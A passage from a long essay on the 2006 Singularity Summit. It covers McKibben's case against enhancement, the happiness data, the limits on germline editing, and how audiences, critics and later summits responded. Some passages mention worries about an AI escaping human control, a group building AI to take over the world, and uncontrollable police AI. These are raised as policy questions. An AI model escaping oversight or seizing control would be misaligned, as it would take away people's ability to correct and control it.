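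Bailey added that immortality was "a self-correcting problem", since anyone who found it empty could choose to die. This addresses boredom but not the scarcity of children that long lives would bring if the population stayed constant. Births each year would then equal the population divided by the average lifespan, so eight billion people would have 100 million babies a year if they lived for 80 years, but 8 million if they lived for 1,000. McKibben quoted the biotechnologist Michael West, who said that if longer lives caused overcrowding, the answer was "to limit new entrants to the human race". McKibben's argument is strongest on the scarcity of children, because one person's decision to die would not reverse it.

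### Are people less happy than they were?

McKibben was partly replying to other speakers on the summit programme when he claimed that we already have enough. *Design-a-kid* describes a 1999 conference at which Max More read a letter complaining to Mother Nature about disease, ageing and poor impulse control, and Nick Bostrom predicted pleasures and loves beyond anything humans have known. McKibben thought they could talk so casually about a posthuman future because they saw nothing special in human life as it is.

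McKibben meant the happiness claim to show that having more does not help. In a chapter of his next book, *Deep Economy*, reprinted in *A McKibben miscellany* (2020), he raised three objections to economic growth: it was producing more inequality than prosperity, running into limits of energy and pollution, and no longer making us happy.

Surveys support a weaker claim than the one McKibben made at Stanford. In 1957 about 35% of Americans told University of Michigan pollsters that they were "very happy". The General Social Survey has asked a nearly identical question since 1972, and in 2006 roughly three in ten gave that answer. Income per person had more than doubled in between, but Americans were no happier, and perhaps slightly less happy. The live blogger reported McKibben's claim as being about "humans, as a whole", but there is no worldwide survey from the 1950s to compare with. Ronald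 Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2008 that happiness had risen since 1981 in 45 of the 52 countries with long-running survey data.

Economists still disagree about whether economic growth makes people happier. Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries did not seem to get happier as they got richer. He argued that people judge their income against other people's, so nobody feels better off when everyone's income rises. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that wellbeing rises with national income, by about the same amount each time income doubles, though they agreed that the United States was an exception. Easterlin replied that they had mistaken short-run recoveries for long-run growth.

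Both sides of the dispute over income and happiness give McKibben some support. If each doubling of income brings the same gain in happiness, someone on $50,000 a year needs another $50,000 to get the improvement that someone on $1,000 gets from another $1,000. But the data are about income, and Bostrom and More were proposing to change the brain. If wealth fails to make people happier because they get used to it, altering that tendency might be the one improvement that would last. McKibben would presumably answer with the example of the sixteen-year-old girl, whose happiness might not be her own. His claim that we have enough therefore depends on his first premise as well as the surveys.

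In *Passing On*, McKibben blames the missing happiness on isolation and states that Americans have half as many close friends as they did 50 years ago. That figure is doubtful. The best-known study, by Miller McPherson and colleagues in 2006, found that the average number of people with whom Americans discussed important matters fell from about three to about two between 1985 and 2004. The sociologist Claude Fischer later argued that much of this drop came from flaws in the survey.

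In *When is enough enough?* (2007), the Science Musings columnist admired McKibben but suspected that he would have been equally happy to say "Enough!" on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, and few people today would want to go back. In 1800 more than a third of the world's children died before the age of five, so anyone who called life good enough then was badly wrong. McKibben's support for ordinary medicine answers part of this criticism, but he still has to show that the right point to stop is the one his generation has reached.

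### Can a society refuse?

McKibben thought restraint made people special. Beavers can't help building dams, he wrote in *Design-a-kid*, but people can decide not to, and in 1999 the American government blew up a working hydroelectric dam in Maine to let the fish through. *Enough* offers larger examples. Ming China abandoned its ocean-going fleet in the fifteenth century and made it a capital crime to build a ship with more than two masts. Tokugawa Japan outlawed guns for two centuries. The Amish examine each new technology and decide whether to accept it.

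Bailey objected that the emperors and the samurai made these decisions for their own benefit, and that the peasants had no say. He is right that neither case shows a free people choosing restraint. The Japanese case also shows how outside pressure can end a refusal, since the country hurried to modernise its weapons after American warships arrived in 1853. The novelist Margaret Atwood, who praised the book in The New York Review of Books, agreed with McKibben about what we should do but was "not too sure we'll do it".

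Heritable gene editing is now a better test than any of McKibben's examples. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

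The pressure has grown since then. In May 2025 three international gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. That autumn a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. So at the start of 2026 the refusal still held, though investors were betting that it would end.

Somatic gene therapy, which McKibben supported, has started to work. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that does not alter the genes patients pass on to their children. Embryo screening has gone further than he wanted. Chessa noted that McKibben recognised how blurred the boundary was between screening out disease and screening out inferior traits, but trusted people to stay on the right side of it. By 2025, American companies were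 selling parents predictions of their embryos' future height and intelligence, though these predictions are weak.

### *Falter* and after

McKibben returned to the subject in *Falter* (2019), where he described advanced AI, germline engineering and climate change as threats to what he called the human game, meaning the whole of human culture and activity. He still distinguished between repairing people who already exist and redesigning those who don't. The main change from *Enough*, which treated genetic engineering as the great danger, was that *Falter* also covered a climate crisis already under way. In *Bill McKibben interviewed by Marcy Darnovsky*, he had discussed genetic engineering and climate change as parts of a single process of technological manipulation of the natural world.

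*Falter* also recommends two inventions, the solar panel and nonviolent protest. McKibben's 2025 book, *Here Comes the Sun*, is about solar power, whose worldwide capacity has been doubling about every three years. Kurzweil based his forecasts on this kind of exponential growth, and McKibben wants it to continue for solar power.

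## How organisers, speakers and the audience responded

### What the organisers wanted

In the press release that Yudkowsky circulated, Todd Davies presented the summit as a public discussion between people who welcomed the singularity and people who thought it unlikely, dangerous or undesirable. At the summit, Hofstadter argued that Kurzweil's version was unlikely, and McKibben argued that it was undesirable. McKibben may have been a late addition, because michaelroyames listed thirteen people on 10 April, including Hofstadter but not McKibben, who was included in the press release three days later.

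People at the Singularity Institute also thought the singularity was dangerous, so the organisers didn't need an outside critic to say so. In April Kip Werking, a reader of Fight Aging!, complained that the Institute's members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, a fellow enthusiast for the Institute's ideas, replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then quoted the mission on the Institute's website, which was to accelerate the singularity to hasten its benefits. Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the real aim was to find out whether friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably benefits people, was feasible, and to build it only if it was.

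Werking still wanted to know why people who feared a disaster weren't trying to delay it. Emerson thought somebody would probably build self-improving AI someday, so it was better to prepare. That answer is reasonable only if the Institute's work helps careful builders more than careless ones.

### Hibbard's complaint

Three days before the summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained on several mailing lists that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear and chemical weapons, and a public movement like the one for consumer safety. Kurzweil had written that no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence would always get round it. Hibbard said Yudkowsky had only contempt for regulation. He thought Bostrom might raise the subject,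 but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of regulating AI.

Hibbard didn't think McKibben filled the gap. He thought it would be shameful to ban technologies that could give everyone a much better life, and politically impossible to get every government to agree to a ban. He wanted people to specify which values they hoped to preserve instead of trying to preserve the world exactly as it was. "Total prohibition" was a fair description of McKibben's position on germline engineering, but too strong for his position overall, since he accepted gene therapy for patients and some embryo screening.

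Hibbard suggested two other speakers, the Dalai Lama and the sociologist James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes answered Hibbard the same day and strongly agreed that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation. His reasons were partly tactical, as he expected calls for complete prohibition and wanted supporters of the technology to propose moderate rules first.

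Jeff Medina replied that Hibbard could submit questions to the summit, and he sent three that afternoon. In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (2006), Hibbard asked whether an AI designed to value human happiness above its own freedom would have any motive to escape human control. He also asked whether a few people with vastly greater intelligence and the same competitive instincts might create a society that most people wouldn't want. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked more bluntly whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who except a government would enforce its safe design. None of the attendees discussed below mentions hearing these questions in the hall.

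Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about AI regulation before. In an exchange that Hibbard (2003) continued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely. Hibbard replied that he supported regulation because unsafe AI was highly probable without it. Yudkowsky was right that nobody can assess a rule until it is written, but Hibbard's failure to draft one in an email didn't show that legislators couldn't do so.

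### Kurzweil's last word

The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* puts Kurzweil's "Follow up" straight after McKibben's talk, so he had a chance to answer both critics. The attendees who wrote the longest accounts of the day don't describe this session. It was probably an informal response to the other speakers, because The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 summit he told the audience he was only responding to what the others had said, not giving a formal talk.

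Kurzweil had already answered both Hofstadter and McKibben in *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had wondered whether our brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's obviously is. Kurzweil replied that researchers were already building working models of parts of the brain, though these models don't show how quickly researchers will understand the rest.

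McKibben had urged environmentalists to consider that the world might already have enough wealth and technology. Kurzweil replied that this ignored much suffering that further progress could relieve. That is a good reply to someone who wants all technology to stop, but McKibben supported ordinary medicine, so Kurzweil still had to show that relieving the suffering required human enhancement as well.

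### What attendees made of the critics

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist listed as a speaker in the press release, posted a photograph from the summit. In *Short Attention Span Theater* he wrote that Hofstadter had used his cartoons to "refute" the prediction of uploading. He reasoned that if uploading became possible anyway, regulators would want animal trials, so a primate would probably be uploaded first, and he imagined a superintelligence descended from bonobos. He seems to have enjoyed the cartoons without considering the question settled.

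Writing two months later, the Science and Reason blogger found Hofstadter's talk as interesting as Kurzweil's and suggested that Hofstadter "had the right attitude". The blogger thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger considered Kurzweil perhaps the most rigorous thinker there apart from Sebastian Thrun, but still didn't find much science in the ideas. The blogger was not interested in McKibben's question of whether the singularity would be good or bad, which was a matter for "mere philosophers and op ed writers", and thought it was much harder to work out what technology could actually do.

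The novelist Cory Doctorow, who also spoke that day, called Hofstadter "my hero" in a Boing Boing post about the recordings. He identified Hofstadter as the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* but didn't mention the content of the talk, so the post doesn't show whether he agreed with it. He also quoted Ken MacLeod's name for the singularity, "The Rapture of the Nerds".

The warmest praise came two years later in the Hacker News thread started by msg. The audience member who remembered the point about exponential curves called Hofstadter's talk "brilliant" and said he had "completely yet classily trashed" Kurzweil's.

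McKibben got a much worse reception from the live blogger on the Responsible Nanotechnology site, whom Fight Aging! quoted. The blogger called his advice to live instead of aiming to live forever a "remarkably shallow platitude", since people could do both. The blogger also accused McKibben of attacking a strawman, because nearly all the futurists the blogger knew cared as much about living now as about living forever. That claim is hard to check, and it doesn't address McKibben's main worry that endless life would take the meaning out of living, because people can care very much about the present and still be mistaken about what makes it matter.

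The blogger also accused McKibben of confusing correlation with cause. Even if people became less happy over fifty years in which technology advanced, technology may not have been the reason. This is a good objection to the claim that technology causes unhappiness, but a weaker one to the claim McKibben needed, that having more hadn't made people happier. A flat or falling trend is some evidence for that claim, although people might have become even less happy without the technology.

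The live blogger was probably Mike Treder or Chris Phoenix, the two people behind the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a volunteer group that promoted the safe use of molecular manufacturing. Cascio interviewed them as Mike and Chris in *Revolution in a Box*. *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) records that Phoenix live-blogged another whole conference for the Center the following year, which makes him a natural candidate, but Treder could equally have covered the Stanford summit.

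Another blogger, LaBlogga (2006), was more worried about the movement than about its critics. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, LaBlogga complained that the movement's leading figures worked in isolation, had no shared vocabulary and preferred theory to action. LaBlogga recommended focused workshops, a technology roadmap and better marketing. Hofstadter also wanted a more disciplined discussion, but he wanted scientists to find out whether the forecasts were true, while LaBlogga wanted people to start making them happen.

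Professional journalists who covered the summit seem to have been more interested in Kurzweil than in his critics. The San Francisco Chronicle preview that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted appeared before the event, so it contains no reactions. In it, Yudkowsky said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, depending on whether people got it right. Dan Farber, editor of the technology news site ZDNet, took photographs at Stanford and probably wrote "The great Singularity debate", one of the posts in the Fight Aging! roundup. The roundup's extract covers only Kurzweil's promises, but the full post may have been more balanced, since the blog is devoted to longer life and chose the passage with that interest in mind.

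### Was the audience on the critics' side?

Two accounts suggest that much of the audience favoured views their writers considered reactionary. "Singularity Summit Summary", a post also quoted by Fight Aging!, expressed dismay that even in Silicon Valley the largest applause went to the "most reactionary views". Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog about macroeconomics and had come to work out what the new technologies would do to the economy, wrote in his Daily Kos diary that he was "stunned" by the reactionary attitude of many speakers and much of the audience. He blamed a "luddite technophobia" that survived even in academia, but admitted that this might be a bit unfair.

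Both writers disliked what they reported, so they had no obvious reason to invent it. But people who expect a friendly crowd may notice every sign of dissent and overestimate how much there is. The live blogger who disliked McKibben's talk may also have written the summary, since the posts have similar titles.

It is also unclear whom the audience was applauding. The author of the summary doesn't name the reactionaries in the quoted passage, and Lepre mentions neither Hofstadter nor McKibben. He lists only the speakers he admired. Besides Kurzweil they were Thrun, who had "actually done something" by building a car that drove itself across the desert, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler and John Smart, who seemed to him the one speaker with a comprehensive view of the good and the bad. (The Science and Reason blogger thought Drexler looked very bored and noticed that he didn't come back after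 lunch.)

Lepre complained that many speakers feared Kurzweil's ideas would end in disaster. This describes Bostrom, whose subject was threats to human survival, and Yudkowsky at least as well as it describes Hofstadter. Some of the "reactionaries" may therefore have hoped to see superintelligence built. Lepre thought the technology worth trying "as long as the risk of creating a disaster is minuscule", but the people he was criticising doubted that the risk was so small.

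Still, a sceptical audience in 2006 is plausible. Admission was free and the hall was on a university campus, so curious and doubtful people could easily come. By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*, and few people pay that much to hear about an idea they don't take seriously. The evidence supports the claim that the critics had a sizeable and noisy following in the hall, but not that they had a majority.

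### Critics at later summits

The Institute gave Hughes a place at the second summit, a year after Hibbard asked for him. Bailey reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007) that about 600 people attended. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), Hughes warned the audience that he might sound a little like Darth Vader. He proposed that minds should need a licence for capacities as dangerous as weapons or cars, and that democratic governments should control the AI equivalents of bombs.

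Hughes also partly answered Yudkowsky's old challenge by pointing to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about 40 countries restricted trade in supercomputers and cryptographic software. This showed that governments could write rules for dangerous computing, though not that such rules would restrain a superintelligence. Hughes acknowledged that the police would probably need AI of their own, and he wasn't sure that people could control it any better than a soldier controls an elephant in battle.

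In 2008 the organisers had Kurzweil debate the science journalist John Horgan, who would interview Hofstadter in 2025. Horgan had set out his position earlier that year in "The Consciousness Conundrum", an essay for a special report by the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. He said he would love to believe in the singularity, but argued that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how the brain's electrical signals become thoughts and memories. His view was close to Hofstadter's doubt about the timetable. He was questioning the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument, which was the move from having data about the brain to understanding it.

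Horgan was less careful in describing the people involved. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the summit "a revival meeting for the faithful" and wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, also in Scientific American, he later admitted that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

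Kurzweil devoted a whole talk to his critics in 2009. The New Atlantis reported that he mainly answered what he called the "argument from incredulity", the claim that computers can't do some particular thing. He listed things computers now did that critics had once said they never would. He added that people stop being impressed by an achievement as soon as they understand how it works. In 2006, Lepre had heard another speaker say much the same about chess.

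Hofstadter was vulnerable to this reply because he had guessed wrong about chess programs. But past surprises don't show when the next one will come, and Hofstadter's complaint at the summit had been largely about dates. The New Atlantis reporter thought Kurzweil had chosen easy targets and avoided his smartest critics, but the audience loved it.

Kurzweil also argued against relinquishment, or deliberately giving up a dangerous technology, which was the kind of restraint McKibben wanted. He said it would deprive people of great benefits, require a totalitarian government to enforce it, and drive the work underground. Many democracies prohibit heritable gene editing, which is evidence against his claim about totalitarianism. There is some support for his claim about underground work, because He Jiankui largely concealed his gene-editing experiment until the twins had been born. The claim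 about lost benefits is harder to judge. National Review advised sceptics to read the 60-page chapter of replies in Kurzweil's book before objecting to anything.

Neither Hofstadter nor McKibben appears on the programme of any summit from 2007 to 2011. The organisers continued to invite people who doubted the pace of progress. In 2010 the biologist Dennis Bray debated the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski on whether anyone would soon emulate living systems realistically. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen spoke about technological stagnation and then debated it with Michael Vassar. No talk at these summits clearly took up McKibben's question, although the novelist David Brin's 2011 talk was called "So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?"
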